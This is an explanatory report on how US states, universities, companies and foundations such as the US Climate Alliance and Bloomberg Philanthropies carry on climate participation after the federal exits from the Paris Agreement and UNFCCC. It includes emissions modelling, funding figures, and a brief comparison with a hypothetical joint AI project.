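# How states, laboratories, universities and companies keep up international participation after their national government withdraws

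## What a country's withdrawal ends and what it leaves in place

On 27 January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and report on their progress. In *So long, Paris*, Schonhardt (2026) called the United States the only country to quit the pact twice. The same day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promised to keep working towards the agreement's goals. His office's press release, *Weak Trump retreats from Paris Agreement as California leads climate action* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026), described a coalition of 24 governors committed to the Paris targets with or without the federal government. His office acknowledged that joining the agreement takes federal action, so the governors could not keep the country in it by committing to its goals.

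When a national government leaves a treaty, an organisation or a joint project, it is fairly common for other bodies in the same country to try to keep taking part. Climate is the best-known case, but British universities did so after Brexit, and American fusion laboratories did so in the late 1990s, when the United States left ITER, the international fusion project, which it later rejoined. Such bodies can pay for things, send people, share data and attend meetings, and in practice much of membership consists of these activities. How much of a government's membership they can replace, and whether it is wise for them to try, matters for any agreement that has to survive changes of government, such as a shared programme to develop AI.

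### The American exits from Paris

President Donald Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a party to the treaty, and the notice takes a year to take effect. The exit therefore took effect in November 2020, the day after the election that Joe Biden won. Biden signed the papers to rejoin when he took office. By January 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the second exit required only the year's notice.

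The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025), Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the exit from the underlying UN climate convention (the UNFCCC), and two United Nations notices by the Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty records. The notices are *United States of America* (2025), on the Paris Agreement, and *United States of America* (2026), on the convention.

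| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | The Paris Agreement enters into force, with the US as a party |
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the US will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | The US gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | First exit takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden signs the instrument of acceptance |
| 19 February 2021 | The US is a party again |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
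| 27 January 2025 | The US gives formal notice |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump announces that the US will also leave the UNFCCC and 65 other bodies |
| 27 January 2026 | Second exit from Paris takes effect |
| 27 February 2026 | The US gives formal notice of leaving the UNFCCC |
| 27 February 2027 | Exit from the UNFCCC takes effect |

The February 2026 notice settled a point that had been unclear for some weeks. Trump's memorandum of 7 January defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, so far as the law permits. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith pointed out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that this fell short of announcing a formal exit. The formal exit is now under way, but the United States remains a party to the convention until late February 2027. (Lawyers disagree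 about whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.)

These legal dates are a poor guide to who was taking part. The first exit lasted 107 days in law. The first Trump administration had turned against the agreement more than three years before that exit took effect, but it stayed in the convention and, in Biniaz and Galbraith's judgement, took a constructive part in its meetings. In 2025, by contrast, the United States was still a party to both treaties but sent no delegation to COP30, that year's conference of the parties to the convention, and did not file its mandatory emissions report. It was still a party to the convention in November 2026, during the talks in Antalya. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that the country was officially absent from those talks while its governors and lawmakers packed the venues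 and promised a return. Biniaz and Galbraith expected that the United States might look much the same outside the convention as it had inside.

### What membership consists of

Membership of an agreement or a joint project consists of legal obligations, a voice and a vote, money, working contributions (staff, data and equipment), and access to results. When a withdrawal takes effect, future obligations and the vote end automatically. Money and work stop when somebody decides to stop them, which may be before or after the withdrawal takes effect, and access to results depends on whether the members publish them. The Paris Agreement and ITER, a large experimental fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in southern France, differ greatly in how they arrange these.

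Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rule on obligations. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that withdraws owes no further performance, but rights and obligations that the treaty has already created survive. Few would survive withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. It requires each party to submit a new national target every five years and report its emissions regularly, and it requires developed countries to provide finance to poorer ones. But the targets themselves are not mandatory, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

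ITER binds its members much more tightly. Under its founding agreement, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), no member could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years, and the host can never leave. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, plus a share of the decommissioning cost if the reactor is already running. The American share of construction is 9.1 per cent, according to ITER.

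When a state leaves the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, nobody else in the country can take over its vote. Each party has one vote, only parties take decisions, and only states and regional economic integration organisations such as the EU can become parties. California cannot join, even though its governor says it has the world's fourth largest economy. A state that has left may still attend as an observer. So may any qualified body, governmental or not, that applies to the secretariat, unless a third of the parties present object. Biniaz told Carbon Brief that the talks run on consensus or near consensus, with American diplomats often acting as brokers. Observers have no power to hold out in these talks, so a governor can press informally for particular wording, but the parties can adopt different wording without the governor's agreement.

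A country's funding may stop before it withdraws or remain due afterward. US contributions normally make up about 22 per cent of the UNFCCC's core budget, and the administration had stopped paying before it gave notice of leaving. It had also cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. Leaving the treaty caused neither cut, and rejoining would not by itself reverse them. A government could leave ITER and still owe money.

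Contributions in kind attract less attention than money and are probably harder to replace. ITER's members deliver nine-tenths of what they owe as finished components, systems and buildings, so if one member stopped delivering, the machine would lack parts that another member's cash could not quickly replace. In climate policy, contributions in kind are mostly data and expert time. Robbie Andrew, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outside groups can currently get "pretty close" to the official American figures for carbon dioxide. Emissions from farming and land use, and of other greenhouse gases, are much harder to estimate. Even these outside carbon dioxide estimates rely on detailed energy statistics from a federal agency, and Andrew saw no guarantee that the agency would keep publishing them.

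A country that leaves a climate treaty can still read everything the treaty's scientists and negotiators publish. ITER's members, by contrast, receive all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates. The ITER agreement requires the project to publish its scientific results, but only after a reasonable delay for securing patents and similar protection. An outsider would therefore get the papers somewhat late and would not have a member's claim to the designs and know-how. The agreement's withdrawal article preserves rights that existed before the exit, so a departing member could presumably keep using what it had already received.

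### Who is left to carry on

Subnational governments (states, provinces, devolved nations, regions and cities) look the most independent on paper, because they have their own elected leaders and usually their own laws and taxes. In a letter to the UN's climate chief on the day Trump ordered the second withdrawal, the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025), the governors' coalition, asserted that its members have broad constitutional authority over climate policy and that a change of president does not alter it. In the same letter, it credited part of their recent progress to federal funding, which a president and Congress can take away. California also deals with foreign governments in its own name. It signed memoranda with Chile, Colombia and Nigeria around COP30, and five with Chinese national, provincial and city authorities in 2023. Such memoranda are generally statements of intent without the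 force of a treaty.

National laboratories are at the other extreme. A national government owns or funds them, and in the United States contractors run many of them under federal direction. They have the equipment and specialists that a joint project needs but little freedom to offer either. NASA, though a federal agency and not a national laboratory, illustrates how quickly such a contribution can stop. It provided the support unit for one of the three working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In early 2025, a year before the government announced that it was leaving the panel, NASA ended the contract for the unit and abolished the post of its chief scientist, who was co-chair of that group.

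Universities and scientific academies fall somewhere in between. They choose their own staff and research partners, though much of their research money tends to come from government. The US government nominated no authors for the IPCC's current round of reports, but Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions. Governments typically pay for their authors' travel, but no federal money was available, so several philanthropies provided funding and a new alliance of American universities and research institutions began raising more. American scientists will help write the reports, but no American official will have a say when governments approve the wording.

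Companies have their own money and equipment, but they need contracts and, for sensitive goods, export licences. In ITER, each member's domestic agency hires the firms, so a firm's participation depends on its government's membership. The United Kingdom left ITER after Brexit, and ITER has since honoured its existing contracts with British companies and institutes but signed no new ones. Such ties end gradually over several years. The ITER Agreement also leaves national export controls in place, so a government could block a delivery even while it was a member.

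Foundations depend least on government. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, promised to cover the missing American payments to the UN after 2017, and Bloomberg and other donors have made a similar promise this time. A foundation can provide money faster than a state legislature can pass a budget, but it can't supply reactor components, and it has no tax office or regulator to collect emissions data from unwilling companies.

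Institutions that want to keep participating after their government withdraws also need the remaining members to agree. ITER may cooperate with institutions in non-member countries only if its council agrees unanimously. It has done so with Australia's nuclear science organisation and Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center. A single council member angry at a departing government could therefore block the same terms for that country's laboratories.

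### A joint AI project

A joint AI project is a research or development programme for advanced AI in which several countries pool money, computing power and staff. The members might train a model together, or only study and test models built by others. Membership would have all five parts: duties to contribute and to follow common rules on safety and security, a seat on the governing council, a subscription, working contributions such as chips, data centres, engineers and test data, and a claim on the results. Those results could include a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough hardware can use to run it. ITER is a closer precedent than Paris, since most of its members' contributions are equipment and labour. It is an imperfect precedent because private companies train the leading AI models and own much of the computing power, so more of the useful contribution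 would come from outside government than in fusion. ITER also publishes its science, whereas the members of an AI project might well keep the weights secret, in which case a country that left would lose far more.

### The argument for carrying on

People who want other bodies to keep up a country's participation, or who want to design agreements that allow this, rely on something like the following argument.

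1. Others can supply the parts of membership that matter.
2. The national government will not or cannot stop them.
3. What they keep alive makes the country's return easier.
4. Their doing so does not make leaving so cheap that the gain is lost.

Whether others can make up for a country's withdrawal depends on the agreement. If the main problem is a shortfall in the secretariat's budget, a foundation can cover it. If the agreement needed the country's consent to be legally bound, or a component that only its national laboratory can make, others may be able to replace very little despite a lot of well-meant effort.

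Participation that a government will not stop is also protected quite differently from participation it cannot stop. A government may tolerate a state's memorandum on methane because it does not much care about it, but it would presumably care about a company sending model weights abroad. Toleration in climate policy is therefore weak evidence of what a government would tolerate in AI.

The claim that continued participation helps a country return is the easiest one to believe on weak evidence. The United States re-entered the Paris Agreement 30 days after Biden signed the papers, following four years of work by governors, mayors and companies. But the return needed only a president who wanted it and a signature, so we can learn almost nothing from its speed about whether their work helped. A weaker argument for continuing doesn't depend on this claim, because keeping half a programme going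 might be worth the trouble even if the country never comes back.

The argument depends on its last premise, which is in tension with the first. The better the substitutes, the less a government loses by leaving, and the more tempting it is to leave. Suppose the bodies that carry on offset a third of the harm an exit does. They are still worth having if their presence raises the chance of an exit by less than half, for example from 20 per cent to something under 30. In general, if they offset a share *s* of the harm, they are worth having as long as they multiply the chance of an exit by less than 1/(1 − *s*). Poor substitutes are therefore worth having only if they barely raise that chance.

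The Paris Agreement provides only limited evidence of how much other governments are tempted to withdraw when they see the effects of an exit being softened. From 2017 they could see American states and foundations trying to soften the effects of the US exit, and by April 2025 no other country had withdrawn, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is mildly reassuring, but most of those countries have no equivalent of California or Bloomberg, so they could not expect the same help if they left.

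## Keeping a country's promises: the US Climate Alliance and America Is All In

Cutting emissions is the part of Paris Agreement membership that affects the climate, and it also looks like the easiest part for bodies other than the national government to take over. Only a party to the agreement can submit the required target and reports, but the cuts are voluntary, and anyone with enough authority over power stations, cars and buildings can make them.

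A US state can cut emissions to help meet the American commitment under the Paris Agreement, but it does not owe those cuts to any other country. Countries that join the agreement accept a duty to report, and the other parties can point to that duty if a country files no report. If Wisconsin misses a Paris target, no foreign government has a claim against it. Neither do the other members of the U.S. Climate Alliance, because the alliance is not legally binding. Governors bring their states in by executive order rather than by an interstate compact, a contract between states that would bind their successors. The only binding rules are the states' own laws, which apply to companies and utilities inside the state. A large polluter in California or Washington has to buy allowances for its emissions whether or not the United States belongs to the Paris Agreement.

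### How the two coalitions formed

The governors of California, New York and Washington founded the alliance on 1 June 2017, the day Trump announced the first exit. Ten more governors had joined by 5 June, including Republicans from Massachusetts and Vermont. The founders promised to meet the US target under the Paris Agreement of cutting emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025. The alliance later added targets of a 50 to 52 per cent cut by 2030 and net zero by 2050. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration set a national target of 61 to 66 per cent by 2035, and the alliance adopted the same range, according to its latest annual report, *Pressing Forward* (2025). A month later, the alliance promised in a letter to the UN's climate chief that the governors would continue the work. The alliance's targets are collective, so no state is responsible for a fixed share.

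The alliance now has 25 members: 23 states, Puerto Rico and Guam. In March 2026, the U.S. Climate Alliance (2026) said its then 24 members accounted for about 55 per cent of the US population and 60 per cent of the economy. Virginia rejoined in April, which will have raised both shares slightly. *State Climate Policies Test Federal Rollbacks* (Jones, 2026) lists Virginia's return among the year's main state developments.

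Montana, Virginia, Nevada and Louisiana each left the US Climate Alliance after a Republican won the governorship, and Virginia rejoined under a newly elected Democrat. *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0* accurately describes the membership as stable through Trump's rollbacks, but elections for governor threaten membership more than elections for president do.

Leaving the alliance has a limited effect because a state's climate laws remain in force. Virginia and Nevada were outside the alliance in October 2025, but *Pathways to 2035* (Zhao, Ordonez Olazabal and colleagues, 2025) points out that Virginia still required its utilities to reach 100 per cent renewable power by 2050, and Nevada required 50 per cent by 2030. A governor can end a state's membership alone but needs the legislature to repeal a statute, so membership is a better guide to what governors want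 than to what state law requires.

The second coalition is broader and looser. We Are Still In had nearly 4,000 members by 2020 (Hultman, Clarke and colleagues, 2020, *Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization*). They included states, cities, businesses, universities, religious communities and tribal groups. Bloomberg and Jerry Brown, then governor of California, set up a sister project, America's Pledge, to count what such groups were doing. We Are Still In later became America Is All In (DDP Initiative, 2025), which now also does the counting, with analysts from the University of Maryland and the energy research group RMI, both of which had worked on America's Pledge (America Is All In, 2022).

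### What a state can do

States have four main tools, and they depend on Washington to very different degrees.

Power-sector standards depend least on the national government. A renewable portfolio standard requires electricity companies to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources, and a clean electricity standard does the same for low-carbon sources generally. In 2025, all 22 states in the US Climate Alliance had one of these standards or a cap on emissions from power stations.

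In a carbon market, a state limits total emissions, makes large polluters hold an allowance for each tonne, and lowers the limit over time. California and Washington run such markets across much of their economies, and a group of north-eastern states runs one for power stations. Oregon has a declining cap but does not let companies trade to comply with it. California shares its market with the Canadian province of Québec, and Washington expects to join them in 2027. Washington finished changing its rules in September 2026, and Governor Newsom of California authorised the link (Washington Governor's Office, *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). California's regulator and Québec still had rules to write. Von Kaenel (2026) reported in *Washington, California and Québec move to link carbon markets* that carbon pricing was coming under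 new political pressure at the same time. If the link goes ahead, it will be a working arrangement with a foreign government that changes what companies pay, which most memoranda do not achieve.

States in the alliance depend most on federal permission in transport, their largest source of emissions at 34 per cent of the total. California can set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the federal ones, and other states can copy them, but only with a federal waiver. Congress and the Trump administration moved to revoke the waiver in 2025. Eleven governors then founded the Affordable Clean Cars Coalition, which has since grown to 13 states, to defend their authority and keep electric car sales growing. Without the waiver, states can still pay rebates, build chargers and regulate the carbon content of fuel, as California, Oregon and Washington do.

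States and cities set almost all building rules. New York State has passed a law requiring new buildings to be all-electric. Colorado, Maryland and Washington set performance standards for existing buildings. Cities also control zoning and waste, and can act where their state will not. Austin, Texas, for example, has a net-zero target for 2040. Building rules work slowly because most of the buildings that will be standing in 2035 already exist.

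How well this approach would work in other countries depends on their constitutions. Hultman and colleagues expect subnational action to achieve more in federal systems than in countries that devolve less power.

### The record against the targets

The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) reported in its September update that its members' net emissions (emissions minus the carbon that forests and soils absorb) were 24 per cent below 2005 levels by 2023. Emissions from electricity had fallen 45 per cent and those from transport 17 per cent. The alliance considers itself within the margin of error of its 2025 target.

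That is generous but not absurd. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2024) first estimated the cut by 2022 at 19 per cent, then raised the estimate to 21 per cent a year later, after the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Rhodium Group, the research firm that does the alliance's calculations, changed their data and methods. Another revision of that size would close the gap between 24 and 26 per cent.

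Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, estimate that national emissions rose 2.4 per cent in 2025, partly because a cold winter increased heating. That left emissions 18 per cent below their 2005 level, compared with 19 per cent below in 2023. If the members' emissions followed the same path, they missed the 2025 target by about three percentage points.

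The alliance's members are much further from meeting their later targets. The consultancy E3 modelled their emissions for the alliance under the federal policies in place in January 2025, and again without those the Trump administration has repealed or is trying to repeal.

| Cut below 2005 levels | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance target | 50–52% | 61–66% |
| Projection with the federal policies of January 2025 | 39% | 48% |
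| Projection after the federal rollbacks | 34% | 39% |

The members are on course to miss the 2035 target by at least 22 percentage points. The rollbacks account for nine of those points. The other 13 were already missing when Biden left office, so having a president who supported the target would not have been enough to meet it.

E3 also modelled the effect of every member adopting 22 further policies, most of them copied from a state or city that already has them. They include a standard of 80 per cent clean electricity by 2035, all-electric new buildings from 2029, and rebates of up to $7,500 per electric car to replace the lost federal ones. The members' emissions in 2035 would then be 20 per cent lower than on the present course. That works out at about 51 per cent below the 2005 level, which would more than make up for the rollbacks but still miss the target by ten percentage points.

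This calculation estimates what the policies would do if adopted. E3's model cannot predict whether legislatures will adopt them, and its users set the uptake of technologies such as electric cars as an input. Several of the 22 policies replace federal money with state money, which may be the hardest part politically.

The alliance's members produce only about 40 per cent of US emissions, so meeting their 2035 target would keep only part of the country's promise. If they met it and emissions elsewhere in the country stayed at the 2023 level, national emissions would be roughly 36 per cent below the 2005 level, based on the alliance's figures. The US had pledged a cut of 61 to 66 per cent. The rest would have to come from states outside the alliance or from the federal government, which has withdrawn the pledge.

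### What the models say about the whole country

Hultman and colleagues made the best-known early estimate of how much non-federal action could achieve. They collected the policies of all 50 states, the 285 largest cities and a set of companies. They then converted the policies into quantities for each sector, such as units of renewable electricity or numbers of electric cars, and removed the overlaps. They fed the sector totals into GCAM, an integrated assessment model that simulates how energy, the economy and land use affect one another. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, used a state-level version of GCAM. *Pathways to 2035* (2025), a technical appendix from the Center for Global Sustainability, documents that version.

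| Study and year | Scenario | Who acts | Cut below 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hultman and colleagues, for 2030 | Current Measures | Everyone keeps existing policies | 25% |
| | Enhanced Non-federal | States, cities and companies do more | 37% |
| | Comprehensive | The federal government does more too | 49% |
| Zhao and colleagues, for 2035 | Current Policies | Everyone keeps existing policies | 35% |
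| | Enhanced Ambition (Low) | Leading states do much more, others a little more | 44% |
| | Enhanced Ambition (High) | All states do much more, and the federal government returns after 2028 | 56% |

The scenario behind the 25 per cent cut in the older study includes federal policies then in force and the closure of coal plants that were losing money, as well as the coalitions' commitments. The study's abstract attributes the cut to "existing commitments alone", which makes it easy to credit the coalitions with all of it. Coal's share of electricity falls from 27 per cent in 2018 to 16 per cent in 2030 in that scenario, and some of that fall would have happened without any climate policy.

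The 2020 study's more ambitious scenarios now look unlikely. To reach a 37 per cent cut in emissions by 2030, the country would have to cut about as much in five years as it did in the previous twenty. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that assesses national climate policies, projects a cut of 20 to 25 per cent by 2030. Its figure leaves out forests and land use, so it is not strictly comparable, but it is close to the study's scenario with no new action.

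The 2025 study has a more cautious design. For each sector, Zhao and colleagues sorted the states and the District of Columbia into three tiers, mostly by the policies they already had. Only the top tier adopts the most ambitious policies, and the bottom tier adopts few new ones. The baseline assumes that the California waiver and the EPA's limits on emissions from power stations and vehicles are gone, and that most clean-energy tax credits have ended early.

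State action without the federal government adds nine points to that baseline, and the most ambitious scenario adds a further 12. That scenario assumes both that the federal government returns and that the lagging states start to act much more like the leading ones. The published totals do not show how much of the 12 points comes from each change. They do suggest that the leading states alone can close less than half of the gap between the present course and the best case.

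The sector results show the same pattern. In 2035 clean sources supply 59 per cent of electricity on existing policies, 63 per cent if the leading states do more, and 80 per cent in the most ambitious scenario. In the same three scenarios, electric cars make up 32, 46 and 80 per cent of new car sales, and the energy industry cuts its methane emissions by 13, 19 and 63 per cent. Further action by the leading states therefore makes a noticeable difference to car sales but rather little to the national electricity mix or to methane. Zhao and colleagues explain that states that have already adopted ambitious policies have limited room to add more. The non-leading states also account for nearly 80 per cent of the growth in electricity demand up to 2035, so most of the new power stations will presumably serve places where the coalitions are weakest.

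Earlier in the year, the same research group's brief *Advancing U.S. Climate Action under Federal Policy Rollbacks* (Zhao, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) estimated that strong non-federal action could cut emissions by 54 to 62 per cent by 2035 under varying degrees of federal rollback or inaction. The group's October study lowered the estimate to 44 per cent without renewed federal action and 56 per cent with it. The researchers deserve credit for reporting the lower figures in a study that Bloomberg Philanthropies paid for and America Is All In promotes.

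Some of the coverage left out this condition. Sustainability Online's *Local government actions ‘can keep US on track’ for Paris Agreement goals* attributed the 56 per cent to non-federal efforts and ambitious state and local measures. Its readers will think the country needs its national government much less than the study implies.

The common worry that a patchwork of state policies wastes money seems to matter less. *Simulating institutional heterogeneity in sustainability science* again used GCAM, but with carbon prices that varied more than threefold between states according to public support. Cutting emissions 80 per cent by 2050 cost only 5.7 per cent more than with one national price. But every state in that experiment had a carbon price. A real patchwork has large gaps, and the experiment didn't estimate their cost.

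### Would emissions have fallen anyway?

The alliance's main evidence that its members make a difference is that they cut emissions by 24 per cent between 2005 and 2023, while the rest of the country cut them by 16 per cent. The members' economies grew by 34 per cent over the same period, so a fall in output does not explain the cuts.

Taken at face value, the comparison implies a modest national effect. If the members had only matched the other states, US emissions in 2023 would have been about 16 per cent below 2005 levels instead of 19 per cent. Those three percentage points are worthwhile in a country that emits so much, but most of the fall was common to both groups.

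Even the three points are hard to credit to the alliance, because 12 of the 18 years came before it existed. Governors who join also tend to lead states where climate laws were already popular. Those laws may explain the faster fall, but so may differences in industry, climate or the age of the states' coal plants. A better test would follow each state before and after it joined and compare it with similar states that stayed out. States that left could also be compared, but Virginia and Nevada kept their renewable standards, so losing membership alone would probably change little.

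There is good evidence that markets caused much of the fall in US emissions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the national decline since 2005 mainly to lower coal use and better energy efficiency. The alliance's own annual report attributes 740 terawatt-hours of growth in renewable generation between 2000 and 2024 to market forces, and says state policies required only 300 of them. Texas, which has never been a member, became a national leader in renewable power for largely economic reasons. In November 2026, Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reported that emissions from electricity were on track to fall for the year despite record demand and federal efforts to support coal.

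The alliance has two reasonable replies. The first is that state policies spill over. Early buyers of wind and solar power helped create the market that later made them cheap, and a standard in one state can lead to new wind farms in the next. If so, member states caused some of the fall in non-member states, and the comparison understates their effect.

Another view is that state renewable energy standards matter most when federal support disappears. While tax credits made renewables cheap, many utilities would have exceeded their state's minimum anyway, so the laws had little effect. Once the credits end, the minimum starts to make utilities use more renewable power than they otherwise would. E3 expects the loss of the credits and of the federal power-plant rules to do the most damage in states without strong standards of their own. On this view, state laws are a safeguard against losing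 federal support, and it would be wrong to judge them by their effect while that support lasted.

The second reply seems stronger, and the next few years will test it. For now, it is likely that state laws made members' emissions fall somewhat faster. There is much less reason to think that the alliance itself added much to the effect of those laws, though it may have helped states copy each other's policies.

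### Counting twice, and counting companies

The coalitions overlap heavily. A solar farm in California might help the state meet its clean-power law, a city meet its renewable goal, and a company meet its pledge to buy clean electricity. If each reports the emissions saving, it is counted three times. Hultman and colleagues dealt with this by working out the overlap within each sector and counting only what each policy added to the others. Their totals are therefore more reliable than any sum of the members' own claims.

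In 2020, the states and cities with climate commitments accounted for 65 per cent of the US population and 51 per cent of its emissions. Zhao and colleagues now put non-federal actors at about two-thirds of the population and three-quarters of the economy. Such figures can overstate how much the coalitions control, because they count everybody who lives in a place whose government has signed up. A mayor in a state with no climate policy may represent a million people but control only the buses, the building permits and the landfill.

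Companies are the least dependable members. A state's renewable standard is law, but a company can usually withdraw a published climate target whenever its management changes its mind. Hultman and colleagues allowed for this by leaving emissions pledges without a binding mechanism out of their base case. They excluded recent clean-power commitments by 24 utilities, voluntary efforts by oil and gas companies to reduce leaks, and the non-binding renewable goals of six states and 142 cities. The 25 per cent estimate would therefore hold even if every company dropped its voluntary target.

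The higher estimates depend on companies keeping their promises. The scenario that reached 37 per cent assumed that companies and cities keep their voluntary promises and that many of them do more. The most ambitious scenario in the 2025 study also relies on bold commitments from businesses, including carmakers, to bring the lagging states along. Broken company pledges therefore weaken the coalitions' claims about what is still possible much more than they reduce what the coalitions have already achieved.

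### Reporting what the government no longer reports

Alliance members also promise to track their progress and report it to other countries. Until recently they could rely on federal numbers for this. The EPA used to publish a national inventory of greenhouse gases every 15 April, as the UNFCCC requires, but failed to do so in 2025 and 2026.

The alliance's result for 2023 depended heavily on that work. Its sources included EPA data that came out only through a freedom-of-information request and that the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, published in May 2025. For some sectors, E3 had state-level figures only up to 2022, so it estimated 2023 from the national trend.

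On 15 April 2026 the University of Maryland published its own inventory of US greenhouse gas emissions (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*). The inventory showed that emissions had barely changed from the year before. Lyon (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the Environmental Defense Fund in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas inventory*. Gina McCarthy, a former EPA head who helps lead America Is All In, has promised that the coalition will track and submit the country's progress if the government refuses to.

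Other countries may well find a university's calculations useful, but the university cannot fulfill the duty to report, which belongs to the United States for as long as it remains a party to the convention.

The states' targets have a similar problem abroad, where the UN's scientists evidently did not regard them as a replacement for the national one. In October 2026 the UN's yearly Emissions Gap Report estimated that the world would warm by 2.6 degrees this century if countries kept their pledges, 0.3 degrees more than the comparable estimate a year earlier. Harlan (2026) reports in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* that, according to the UN's scientists, the United States had increased the odds of greater warming by abandoning its 2024 pledge. The alliance still had the same target, a cut of 61 to 66 per cent by 2035.

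## Speaking and paying for an absent government

Governors have some power over emissions, but they attend a COP only as observers. They can hold events, meet ministers and sign side agreements, but cannot negotiate, vote or block decisions. Funding is not restricted to national governments, and foundations have replaced some of the money the absent government used to provide.

### From Bonn to Antalya

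The unofficial American presence began as an addition to an official one. The federal government ran no pavilion at COP23 in Bonn in November 2017, so Bloomberg and other private donors paid for one, where governors, mayors and company executives put on their own programme. But American diplomats still took part in the negotiations, and foreign ministers could ask them what the US government would accept.

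US diplomats were absent from COP30 in Belém in 2025, but California signed a wildfire partnership there with the Brazilian state of Pará, in addition to its memoranda with national governments.

The delegation to COP31 in Antalya in November 2026 included more than 120 state, local and business leaders, according to Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026). It included 18 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, former vice president Al Gore, former secretary of state John Kerry and Governor Newsom, a possible presidential candidate in 2028. *U.S. Democrats Attend COP31* (Luby, 2026) also lists the governors of Minnesota and New Mexico and eight mayors. The State Department refused the lawmakers its usual help with travel, so private donors paid for their trip.

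Newsom brought the heads of the state agencies for natural resources, farming, utilities and air quality (Governor's office, *As Trump leaves America’s seat empty, Governor Newsom leads California delegation*, 2026). Unlike the members of Congress, these officials can carry out what they agree to. The Democrats had just won both chambers, but Trump has promised to use his veto (New Vision, *Triumphant Democrats descend on COP31 snubbed by Trump*, 2026), so the lawmakers could mostly offer reassurance. One of them, Mike Levin of California, counted 60 to 70 meetings in which the group tried to signal its commitment. Another, Raul Ruiz, spoke of bringing the country fully back into the UN climate convention in 2029.

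California signed a memorandum with Portugal in Antalya. The governor's office presented it in *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026) as one of several new partnerships on clean energy, wildfires and climate action. Newsom also met President Lula of Brazil, whose government had agreed in September 2025 to work with California on carbon pricing, clean transport and air quality. Spain's environment minister, Sara Aagesen, said her country was preparing agreements with California and Washington State.

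These are sensible subjects for a state, since California has fire crews, a carbon market and many grid batteries. But at a COP, other governments mainly want three things from the United States that no governor can promise on its behalf: a national emissions target, money for poorer countries, and support for particular wording.

### What other countries made of it

Ilana Seid, Palau's UN ambassador and chair of the Alliance of Small Island States, told reporters in Antalya that the United States is "incredibly persuasive" when it negotiates. Seid said that without it, no big country was really trying to influence decisions. The Marshall Islands' environment minister, Jess Gasper Jr., also looked to the US for leadership, but told a press conference that state and local decisions "can make a major difference", as Volcovici reported. Denmark's climate minister, Samira Nawa, concluded that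 everyone else would have to do their part.

A minister's kind words to a reporter are weak evidence because they take little effort. Spain's planned agreements are better evidence because they will take up officials' time. Together, the comments and the agreements suggest that other governments value the unofficial Americans as partners in practical work and as a sign of what might come after Trump, but still miss the US government's negotiators.

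It is less clear that the American absence made the talks go worse. Any US delegation would realistically have been Trump's, and it could have obstructed almost anything under the consensus rule. But Jose Reyeros of the Make Polluters Pay campaign argued that American absence makes it easier for other governments to avoid strong action. Both effects are plausible, and observers can do little about either.

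What unofficial representatives say abroad also depends on politics at home. Jean Lemire, Québec's climate envoy, said that before the midterm elections some American state and local governments had feared federal retribution if they did too much on climate change, but that this had "completely changed" afterwards. If he is right, these governments were most cautious when the federal government was strongest, which is when other countries most needed to hear from them.

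### Paying the secretariat

The UNFCCC secretariat has a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027. ThePrint reported that China's share of it has risen from 15 to 20 per cent, close to the American share of 22 per cent. On 30 June 2026, the United States owed €15.4 million, about two-fifths of what all countries owed (UNFCCC, 2026). China, which has no plans to leave, owed €9.7 million. Late payment is normal. The UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026) shows that 148 parties had not yet paid their 2026 contributions in full.

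Michael Bloomberg first helped fill the UNFCCC's funding gap during Trump's first term, including with a $4.5 million pledge reported in BusinessGreen's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $4.5m to help plug UNFCCC funding gap*. His foundation kept giving under Biden, and its $4.5 million in 2024 made it the secretariat's largest non-state funder that year, according to Climate Home News' *After Trump’s pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap*.

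In January 2025 Bloomberg promised more, saying in *Meeting our Paris Climate Agreement goals without federal action* that the foundation and other American funders would fulfil the country's commitments under the agreement. That November the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced that the foundation would fill the gap in the core budget (Table.Media, *UNFCCC budget*, 2025). The foundation paid $12.05 million in the first months of 2026.

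| Item | Sum |
|---|---|
| US contribution to the core budget for 2026, unpaid | €8.5 million |
| US arrears from before 2026, unpaid | €7.0 million |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies' payment in 2026 | $12.05 million |
| US pledges to the Green Climate Fund, cancelled | $4,000 million |

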